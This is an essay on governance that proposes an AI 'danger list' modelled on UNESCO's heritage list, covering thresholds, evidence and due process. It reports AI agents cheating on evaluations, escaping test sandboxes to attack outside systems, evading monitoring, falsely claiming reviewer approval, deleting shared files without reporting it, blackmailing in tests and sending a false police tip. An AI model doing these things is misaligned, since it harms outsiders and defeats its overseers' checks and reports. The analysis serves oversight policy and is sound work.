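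Another proposal, *AI Model Registries* (2024), recommends that national governments keep a database of the most advanced models and that developers report safety information before public release. Such a register would cover every model above some size, whether or not it is safe. The EU's AI Act already requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", but a model usually qualifies because of the computing power used to train it, not because anyone has found a fault.

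The best evidence that naming individual products can work comes from face analysis. In 2018 the Gender Shades audit published the error rates of three commercial programs that classify people in photographs as male or female. Raji and Buolamwini tested the programs again a few months later in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). All three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 35% to 17% at IBM, from 21% to 2% at Microsoft and from about 35% to 4% at Megvii. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 22% for the same group.

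Nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's programs in the first round, so they may have been improving too. The fault was also easy to measure and fairly cheap to fix. Still, the audit named particular products and a single failing, and the companies that made those products responded within months.

Otherwise, the choices below about how an AI danger list might work are inferred from the heritage procedure and the other lists, and are not anyone's published proposal.

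### Company, model, deployment or practice

A list of whole companies would be too broad, because a company sells many products and one may be dangerous while the rest are not. A customer who read that a company was "in danger" would not know which product to stop using, and the company would have little reason to repair one product if its others kept it on the list. Companies are still the easiest thing to shame, because they have lasting names and employees who care about them, and existing ratings of AI developers mostly assess whole companies.

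An AI list could name specific models, which anyone with access can test, but the same model behaves differently in different settings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. The experiments involved six leading models and 20,111 agents (programs in which a model carries out a task by itself). Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model could therefore pass a test of one agent working alone and still become unreliable in a team.

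A deployment is more like a heritage site than a model is, since it has a particular setting, particular threats and usually an organisation that can correct them. The law also distinguishes a model from its use. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that a company that builds a product on someone else's model must itself comply with the EU's AI Act, even if the model's developer has signed the EU's code of practice. But there are far more deployments than models, and outsiders can't see most of them. For example, people outside a bank might never learn that it uses an internal assistant.

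A list could also cover safety practices, such as releasing a model without a report on its safety tests. Such a lapse would be easy to check and correct. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card would have qualified immediately. The drawback is that such a list, like the company ratings, can reward paperwork.

The most useful entry would probably name the exact version of a model, the use in which the danger arises, and the organisation able to remove that danger, for example "model X as a coding agent with permission to delete shared files". A practice would get its own entry only when it creates a danger across several products.

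Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a poor fit for such a list. The developer can publish a better version but can't recall the copies already downloaded, so correcting the threat would fall to the thousands of organisations running the model. A listing could warn them, but it would put little pressure on anyone in particular.

### What an AI product has to lose

Unlike World Heritage sites, most AI products have no official status to lose and no agreed statement of the qualities they should keep. A listing would still publicize a fault, but the developer could dispute the standard used to judge the product.

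Certification could define what an AI list covers and supply the evidence it needs. Auditors can already certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But the standard covers a company's management procedures, so a certified company can still sell a dangerous model.

Registration might do better. *AI Model Registries* describes a registry with a public section and discusses registration as a "stamp of approval". An earlier proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2023) would make it illegal to use certain large models unless they were registered, so customers could ask a developer for proof of registration. That would make registration worth having, but it would also make the government appear to have vouched for every registered model, and officials might be reluctant to admit that one was unsafe.

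The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers something like a heritage site's statement of value. Companies that sign it write a safety framework and a report on each model. They must give the EU's AI Office details of the model's design, tests and safeguards on request. The public gets only summaries, and a company need not publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one. A committee could still hold a company to what it promises in its summaries.

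But signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A developer can also protect itself by promising little. By contrast, a government nominating a World Heritage site has to make strong claims about the site's value to get the title. An AI company would have a similar reason to make strong claims about safety only if customers demanded them.

Government purchasing gives a service a status that affects its revenue. In the United States, cloud services need authorisation under the FedRAMP programme before federal agencies can use them, and the programme publishes the names of authorised services. FedRAMP deals mainly with information security, so it would need new criteria for model behaviour. Authorisation would also matter little to companies that sell mostly to the public.

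A list could apply one minimum standard to every product without requiring any prior status, as food agencies do when they recall contaminated food. This would cover companies that refuse to sign anything, but developers would not have agreed to the standard in advance. For AI, the most workable baseline is probably a short minimum standard for everyone, plus each company's own published promises.

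### Proven danger and potential danger

Several events in the summer of 2026 would be candidates for an AI version of "ascertained danger", the Danger List's term for proven danger. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

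In August, Britain's AI Security Institute and OpenAI disclosed further cases on the same day. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent faked identities to plant malware and another broke into a real website. The British cases involved agents built on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

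These agents were being tested, so a list restricted to products on sale would have missed them, although the harm reached outsiders. But the testers could stop each test as soon as they noticed the problem, so the danger from that test would have passed by the time a committee met. The practice of running capable agents in environments that don't contain them might continue, and the committee would do better to list that practice.

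Potential danger would cover warning signs that appear before anyone is harmed, such as a release without a safety assessment, a developer relaxing its own safety limits, or test results showing that a model often breaks rules.

A framework that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in 2025 similarly distinguishes red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, from yellow lines, which are specific threat scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes. It defines a scenario by where a model is running, who or what poses the threat, and which abilities the threat requires. This supports listing deployments, because a model's abilities are only one of the three factors. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests recent models for five dangers, including cyber attacks, strategic deception and self-replication.

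Setting a threshold for listing is harder than naming the dangers. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AISI, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. If one instance of cheating were enough for listing, all five would qualify, so the threshold would need to specify how often a model must cheat to be listed.

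### A 10% limit on cheating

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, has the kind of figures a limit would need. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats, and averages the results. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

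Suppose a list included any model that cheats in more than 10% of runs. The figure is arbitrary and not Gray Swan's.

| Model | Developer | Cheating score | On the list at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | No |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | Yes |
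| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | Yes |

Google and Anthropic each have models on both sides of the limit, which is a strong reason not to list whole companies. At least nine of the 20 models that Gray Swan tested would go on the list. Under 5% of World Heritage sites are on the Danger List, and a list that included almost half the models would not single any of them out. With a limit of 50%, only Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would remain on the list.

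#### Choosing the test

A different test would produce a different list. Gray Swan also measures prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on this test, with attacks succeeding 2.3% of the time, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, with attacks succeeding 94.3% of the time.

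These figures give the chance of at least one success in 15 attacks. If the attacks were independent, 94.3% would correspond to about a 17% chance of success per attack. A limit on prompt injection success would therefore need to specify the number of attempts. If a list applied a limit to each of the 17 benchmarks, most models would probably exceed at least one limit.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of test. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that he was evaluating its chess ability. Astra used a chess program in all 20 games without disclosing it. When he also defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, but the model had arguably misunderstood the rules the first time.

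Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tried something similar on a larger scale for Dreadnode, a security company. He gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 attempts audited. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% without a warning to 8.5% with the harshest warning, although four models cheated more often when warned. Whether the models on average exceed a 10% limit therefore depends on the prompt.

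Testers also differ in how much cheating they detect. Under the basic instructions, 37.1% of the successes in Kouremetis's study involved cheating, while an earlier review by NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3% of its records for the same benchmark. The two figures have different denominators and cover different models, but those differences can't easily explain so large a gap. NIST warns that its figures show what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on human or AI judges by planting shortcuts whose use software can detect automatically. This makes the count more reliable but limits it to the planted cheats.

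A rate also doesn't measure how serious each case is. An agent that deletes another team's files once in a hundred runs may be more dangerous than one that fakes a trivial test result once in ten. Article 11(4) requires "serious and specific dangers", so an AI list would need to measure harm as well as the rate.

#### Sampling error

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, and Gray Swan gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. A rough calculation, assuming 125 independent runs per model (25 scenarios, five times each), gives 95% ranges of about 4% to 14% for Gemini 4 Neon and about 9% to 21% for Claude Opus 5. The true ranges may be wider, because repeats of one scenario tend to end the same way. The test therefore can't show whether either Gemini 4 Neon or Claude Opus 5 is above or below 10%.

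The simplest remedy is to list a model only when its whole range lies above the limit. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would still qualify easily, while Claude Opus 5 would get more testing first. This rule would leave some dangerous models off the list for a while. But a wrong listing would harm the list, since every company named later would cite the mistake.

#### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in use. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the company's older model Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of cases where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of cases where it stated that the scenario was a test. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* made a similar comparison for cheating on a programming task.

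A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. A model that cheats in 62.8% of runs has a problem whether or not it suspects a test, whereas a rate of 0.8% could mean that the model behaves well or that it guessed it was being tested. Such scores are more suitable for a danger list than for a certificate, because listing would depend only on bad results.

Records of actual use provide a check. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce, a non-profit evaluator. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. But few outsiders can get records like these, and the users who share them may not be typical.

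#### The tester's interests

Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models ranked in the top four places for cheating.

Nothing suggests these ties changed the results. Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection, and Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment. But Gray Swan keeps the test items private to prevent developers from training on them, so a company can't fully check a bad score. A listing would be easier to defend if a second tester, with no business ties to the industry, had repeated the result.

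### Where the evidence would come from

Each source of evidence about heritage sites has a rough AI counterpart, apart from one that has no heritage equivalent.

| Heritage source | AI counterpart | What it can see | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' own reports | Incident reports to regulators | Serious incidents that a developer has noticed | Developers, by not reporting; regulators, by keeping reports confidential |
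| Reactive monitoring missions | Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI | Internal models and information | The developer, in part |
| None | The European Commission's powers | Documents and models that it demands | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| Advisory bodies' technical reviews | Government institutes | Behaviour in tests, sometimes before release | The government, or a developer that refuses early access |
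| Satellite images | Outside tests | Behaviour of released models | Only the tester |
| Letters from residents and campaigners | Whistleblowers and incident databases | Internal failings; faults that users notice | Employers, through secrecy agreements; nobody, for public posts |

#### Incident reports

Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice adds deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours.

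These laws define incidents narrowly. California's definition mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might not qualify.

Publication is an even bigger obstacle. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the emergency office will publish only an anonymous annual summary. The organisers of a danger list couldn't identify a deployment from that summary, so they would need the regulator's cooperation or a change in the law.

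Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford argue for a broader system, like those in healthcare and transport, that collects reports from both a model's developer and the businesses that use it. Many risks depend on context and appear only after release, so these businesses may see them first. The businesses also have less reason than the developer to hide the risks, unless a report would expose their own mistakes.

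#### Official powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and UNESCO has no comparable power. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

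An independent scientific panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU. This is close to an expert proposal for a danger listing, though the alert goes to officials and not to the public. The Commission would be the best-informed source for an AI list, but it might disclose little because it must protect trade secrets in whatever it collects.

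Government institutes publish more freely. Britain's institute has reported cheating by models from named companies, but it has no legal right to see a model before release and depends on developers' goodwill for early access.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to narrow the gap between what the company knows and what outsiders know. METR will publish its risk assessments, which Anthropic can't veto, though it can require limited redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential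 information and ask for delays, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

These evaluators can see far more than a UNESCO mission, which typically makes one visit. They could report on a model before its release, in time for the developer to change it. But they can't grant themselves access. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that hoping for future access gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient now, and that no conflict-of-interest policy can remove that reason. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

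The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate and accept no payment that depends on their findings. In an earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the forum's members have close financial and personal ties to the industry. Transluce, for example, got 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It took no money from the companies themselves. Such donors can't edit a report, but many of them presumably still own shares whose value a danger listing could reduce.

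Embedded evaluators would therefore be able to provide valuable evidence for a list but would be poorly suited to deciding what goes on it. It would help if their contracts let them tell the list's organisers that a redaction had removed something important, even if they could not reveal what.

#### Whistleblowers and the public

Employees may know about a danger that their company has not reported or shown to an evaluator. SB 53 protects staff who manage the gravest risks when they report to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office has a confidential reporting channel. Neither gives employees a general right to go to the press or to a list run outside government. Such a list might learn of a problem only from someone willing to break a secrecy agreement.

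Although users see less, they can speak more freely. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier sorted the 3,607 it had by type and severity, rating 121 (3.4%) as severe and about 41% as negligible. Nobody has verified the reports, and popular products will attract more complaints however safe they are, so the totals can't show which deployment is most dangerous.

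Complaints can help the list's organisers decide which products to investigate. After several similar complaints about one product, the organisers could ask its developer for an explanation, as UNESCO does with governments, and publish the question and the date they sent it.

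## Who would decide, how a developer would leave the list, and what listing would cost

The organisers of an AI list would need enough standing that developers would answer their questions. Four kinds of body could plausibly run the list. The comparison, rules and deadlines below are again inferences, based partly on court rulings about other government lists.

| Listing body | Authority | Independence | Access to evidence | Risk of defamation suits |
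|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of states | High, if the main AI countries join | Weak, because members protect their own companies | Whatever members choose to share | Very low |
| National regulator | Legal force in one country | Depends on the government of the day | Best, if the law lets it demand documents | Low, though courts can review its decisions |
| Network of government AI institutes | Technical respect, but no legal power | Moderate | Good, often before release | Low |
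| Independent non-profit | Only its reputation | Free of governments, but needs donors | Outside tests and what companies offer | High |

A committee of states would have the same problems as the World Heritage Committee, but worse. Most of the strongest models come from the United States and China, so each government would always have a reason to defend its own companies and list the other country's.

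A regulator can compel evidence, as the European Commission now can, and a developer can challenge its decisions in court. But governments also buy AI, promote it and quarrel with the companies that make it. The institutes have the expertise, but Britain's relies on developers' goodwill to see models before release. Developers might withdraw that goodwill if an institute's report could lead to a listing that the institute had also voted for.

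A non-profit could start soonest but would be the easiest to sue. In the United States, a well-known company normally has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. English law is harder on publishers, who generally have to prove that a statement was true or that publishing it was in the public interest, although a company must first show serious financial loss. Even a suit that fails can use up a small charity's money. The non-profit would therefore be safer reporting a measured result, such as how often an agent deleted other people's files, than calling a product "unsafe".

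### Separating the finding from the decision

No single body does well on every criterion, which is a reason to divide the work. Experts from the institutes and independent testers could write a finding on whether a deployment meets the threshold. A separate panel would then decide whether to list the deployment, and would publish the finding with its decision even when it disagreed with the finding.

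UNESCO publishes its experts' advice, so outsiders know that the Committee overruled ICOMOS on Vienna. An AI list could go further and require the panel to state in writing which part of the finding it rejected.

Publishing the experts' finding before the panel decides does the developer much of the harm that a listing would, because customers who read that experts consider a product dangerous may stop using it without waiting for the decision. The developer should therefore be able to reply before the finding is published, and its reply should appear with the finding.

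A non-profit panel with a fixed term and several sources of money is probably the best body to make listing decisions. It would have no contracts to award and no developers of its own to protect. Regulators could then decide under their own laws whether an entry justified further action. But a developer could ignore the panel, at least until some large customers or regulators began to use its list.

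### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon has already given one AI developer an official label with heavy consequences, designating Anthropic a risk to its supply chain in 2026. No American company had received that label before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

The contract dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to drop those as well. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it. The formal letters followed in early March.

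The Pentagon relied on two laws, which sent the case to two courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The whole justification was a four-page memo, which Anthropic first saw during the lawsuit. The main risk it cited was that the company might switch off or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. The court concluded that the company could have easily cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had asked.

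Other facts made the label hard to believe. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered using emergency law to compel the company to supply Claude because it was essential to national security. Immediately after the designation, the Pentagon continued to negotiate a contract.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the label. The court held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April it had also refused to suspend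 the designation, balancing the limited financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

The government's case is partly reasonable. An army may not want to depend on a supplier whose terms forbid some lawful operations, and even the California court accepted that the Pentagon can choose its own vendors. But telling every military contractor to cut off the company is a much bigger step than declining to buy from it, and the government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to give that order.

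CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read the statute as not requiring hostile intent, because the law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive sabotage. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, so its warning that the ruling puts other contractors at risk isn't neutral.

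On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending in the second half of November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, the legal writer Samuel Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation the appeals court reviewed still stands.

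Like the Danger List, the majority's reading applies to a danger regardless of who is to blame. That approach works for heritage because each site has a written statement of the qualities at stake. The Pentagon had no comparable baseline and no test that Claude had failed. By the time of the California judgment, the government accepted that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company. An AI list without a narrow, published definition of danger could be used against any developer that annoyed the people running it.

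### What a developer should get before a listing

A ruling on another Pentagon list shows what American law requires of a government body that lists companies. The Pentagon publishes a yearly list of "Chinese military companies", and in 2024 it included Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held for the D.C. Circuit on 18 August that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and let it respond before deciding.

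Hesai had this right because the list both damaged its reputation and shut it out of some government contracts. Reputational harm alone would not normally have been enough. An American agency could therefore skip the hearing for a list that only names products, but it would usually owe developers one once a listing barred them from contracts.

Other bodies can later attach legal penalties to a list that began as purely reputational. Congress ordered the list of Chinese military companies in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, and later laws barred the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security from contracting with the companies on it. The organisers of an AI list can't be sure that it will remain purely reputational, so they should offer developers a full hearing from the start.

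A workable procedure might look like this. The numbers of days are illustrative.

| Step | Ordinary case | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, with the proposed entry and the evidence | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Developer's reply | By day 14 | Within 48 hours |
| Experts publish their finding and the reply | Day 21 | Day 3 |
| Panel decides | Day 30 | Day 3, for 30 days only |
| Appeal decided | Within 30 days of listing | Within 10 days of listing |
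| Corrective measures due | Usually within 90 days of listing | Set when the panel confirms the entry |
| Outside check of the measures | Within 21 days of the developer's report | The same |

The notice should contain the exact wording of the proposed entry, so that the developer knows what it has to answer. When the organisers have to protect a whistleblower or keep a security flaw secret, they should give the developer a summary detailed enough to dispute.

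Corrective measures need to describe a result that someone else can check, such as "no agent can delete shared files without a person's approval", rather than a general aim like "improve safety culture". The panel should set the measures when it lists the product and should not add more unless it finds a new danger. Otherwise a developer could never be sure that finishing the work would get its product off the list.

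The outside check should decide whether an entry is removed. If the developer passes, the entry comes down within a few days without another vote. If it fails, the panel can't remove the entry as a favour. This rule would have kept Vienna on the Danger List. It would also protect a developer from a panel that wanted to keep it listed out of dislike.

Appeals should go to people who took no part in the listing. The Pentagon reviewed its own designation of Anthropic in June 2026 and upheld it (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). Courts are more independent but slow; Hesai won its ruling more than two and a half years after it first went on the Pentagon's list, and by then the Pentagon had put it on a new list.

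### Listing models that may soon be gone

If the panel met only once a year, as the World Heritage Committee does, it would often list a model that few people still used, while the model's successor might have the same fault. Even the 30 days in the table is a long time for software that can reach millions of users on its first day.

A developer could also escape a listing by quickly replacing the listed version with a nearly identical one under another name and declaring the danger over. The successor should therefore inherit the entry until it has taken the test that the old version failed. That test should come first in the queue, so that a developer that has fixed the problem doesn't wait weeks under an inherited entry.

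Some dangers, such as an agent that is still attacking outside systems, are too urgent to allow two weeks for a reply. In these cases the developer would have 48 hours to answer, and three panel members could be on call to make a provisional entry on the third day. They should have to show that harm is under way or likely within days, that the developer has not stopped it, and that a two-week delay would make it worse. The entry would lapse after 30 days unless the full panel confirmed it. If it lapsed, the organisers would announce this as prominently as the original warning.

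The courts have left the limits of urgency unclear. In the Hesai case, Garcia wrote that the government needed a specific reason to skip the hearing, not just a general appeal to national security. Less than six weeks later, different judges on the same court upheld Anthropic's immediate listing on urgent grounds. In its April order, the court had described what kind of urgency justifies a shortened procedure as a difficult question.

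Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to use it. There may have been good practical reasons for a gradual change, but if the people declaring an emergency plan to keep using the product, they can usually wait two weeks to hear from its developer.

### What could follow from a listing

The mildest useful consequence is an inspection. A regulator could agree to open an inquiry whenever the panel lists a deployment in its territory. An inquiry takes up the developer's time and reduces its privacy somewhat, but it produces evidence, and the regulator doesn't have to assume that the panel was right.

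Public procurement would have more force. A government could stop new purchases of the listed product for the listed use until the developer had made its corrections. The limit to one use matters because a coding agent that deletes shared files may still translate well, and a ministry would have no reason to stop using it for translation. Anthropic estimated that the far broader ban of February would have cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

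Insurers could ask on their forms whether a customer uses a listed deployment, and charge more or refuse to cover losses from it. They have a financial reason to read the list carefully, which many other readers lack. The pressure would fall on the businesses that use the model, and they would pass it on to the developer. But an insurer with little data on AI losses might exclude AI from its policies, and then the list would not affect the price.

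App stores and cloud hosts could act fastest, because a few companies control access to most users. That control also makes them the most dangerous enforcers, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell their own AI products and would sometimes have to decide whether to remove a competitor. A warning label beside the product would be safer than removal, and it could link to the list entry so that users could judge for themselves.

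Investors could write the list into their lending rules, as Deutsche Bank did with World Heritage status. This would work best for companies that need outside money soon. It would probably have little effect on a division of a very profitable company.

The list's organisers won't fully control these consequences, whoever applies them. After Hegseth's order, several law firms warned clients that they might want to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, although the order had no legal basis. Cautious companies tend to read a warning broadly, so each entry should state which versions and uses it does not cover.

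### Whether heavier consequences backfire

One objection is that all this would defeat the list's purpose. The more a listing harms a developer, the more the developer will spend on lawyers and lobbyists, the less it will disclose, and the more reluctant the panel will be to list anyone.

Much of the heritage record supports this, since ministers who feared a listing fought it and Committee members grew reluctant to impose one. The American cases also involved lawsuits, which can last longer than several generations of models. A non-profit would be especially vulnerable to a lawsuit, because a developer that had lost a large contract could sue for a specific sum.

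Governments lobby even when listing has light consequences, as Australia and Austria did over the Danger List. The FATF's grey list probably costs some countries money, yet the FATF keeps adding and removing countries. One likely reason is that its experts' ratings determine which countries are eligible for listing, so governments have less to gain from allies than they do at UNESCO. Heavy consequences seem to do the most harm when the people deciding have wide discretion and close ties to those they judge.

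The objection about disclosure is harder to answer. The FATF can send a team to read a country's laws, which are public. Much of the information needed for an AI list is in a developer's private records, and the developer can decline to look for it.

A sensible compromise is to make the consequences depend on how the developer responds. A new entry would bring publicity and an inspection. Procurement limits would start only if the developer missed its deadline, and would end when the entry was removed. The developer would therefore have something to lose by waiting, unlike a country whose site has been on the Danger List for more than a year. A mistaken listing would also do limited damage during an appeal.

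### The Philadelphia tip, from notice to removal

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The company had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

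The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, and two days later published a report on this and other unintended actions. In some, Claude had exploited simple software flaws to run commands or bypassed limits on access to public data. Several of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

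The model sent the tip the day before the World Heritage Committee opened its 2026 session, and nobody knew about it until long after the session had ended. On UNESCO's calendar, a decision would have had to wait until the following summer.

Under the ordinary procedure above, the organisers could have sent a notice on Monday 12 October, but they would have had to decide what to name. Claude Haiku 4.5 as sold to customers is a poor candidate, because the model was doing a task that Anthropic had set. The better entry is the practice of "running Claude agents on live websites with no technical barrier to submitting forms".

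Anthropic's reply, due on 26 October, would have been fairly strong. Nobody had acted on the tip, and the company had notified every agency involved, briefed the White House, restricted some kinds of internet access during testing and begun to change its training. But the experts would have had earlier incidents to weigh against that reply. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure in July that several models, including Claude Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests.

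One tip in a spam folder would probably not count as a "serious and specific" danger, but repeated tests that reach outsiders without their knowledge might, particularly when the developer takes 81 days to warn one of them. If detectives had believed the tip, they could have spent most of those 81 days investigating it. The decision would have been close, but suppose the panel listed the practice on 11 November.

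The corrective measures would need to fit this failure. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built an automatic monitor that blocks a model when it tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Philadelphia model did neither. It had permission to be on the website and filled in a public form, so that monitor might well have let it through.

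The panel could instead require a barrier that stops agents from submitting anything to a live website without a person's approval. Anthropic would also have to check its test records every day and warn anyone affected within 72 hours of finding a problem. The deadline would be 9 February 2027.

Outside evaluators could test the barrier by sending agents to dummy websites with forms. If none of 300 independent attempts got through, the evaluators could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 1%. That would be far too weak a guarantee by itself. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Even if only a small fraction of runs involve live websites, a failure rate just under 1% could mean thousands of wrongly submitted forms. The evaluators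 would also need to inspect the barrier's design and read a sample of real records.

If Anthropic reported on 18 December that it had finished, the evaluators would have until 8 January to confirm it. The entry would then be removed after about two months, and the file would stay public with a note on what had changed.

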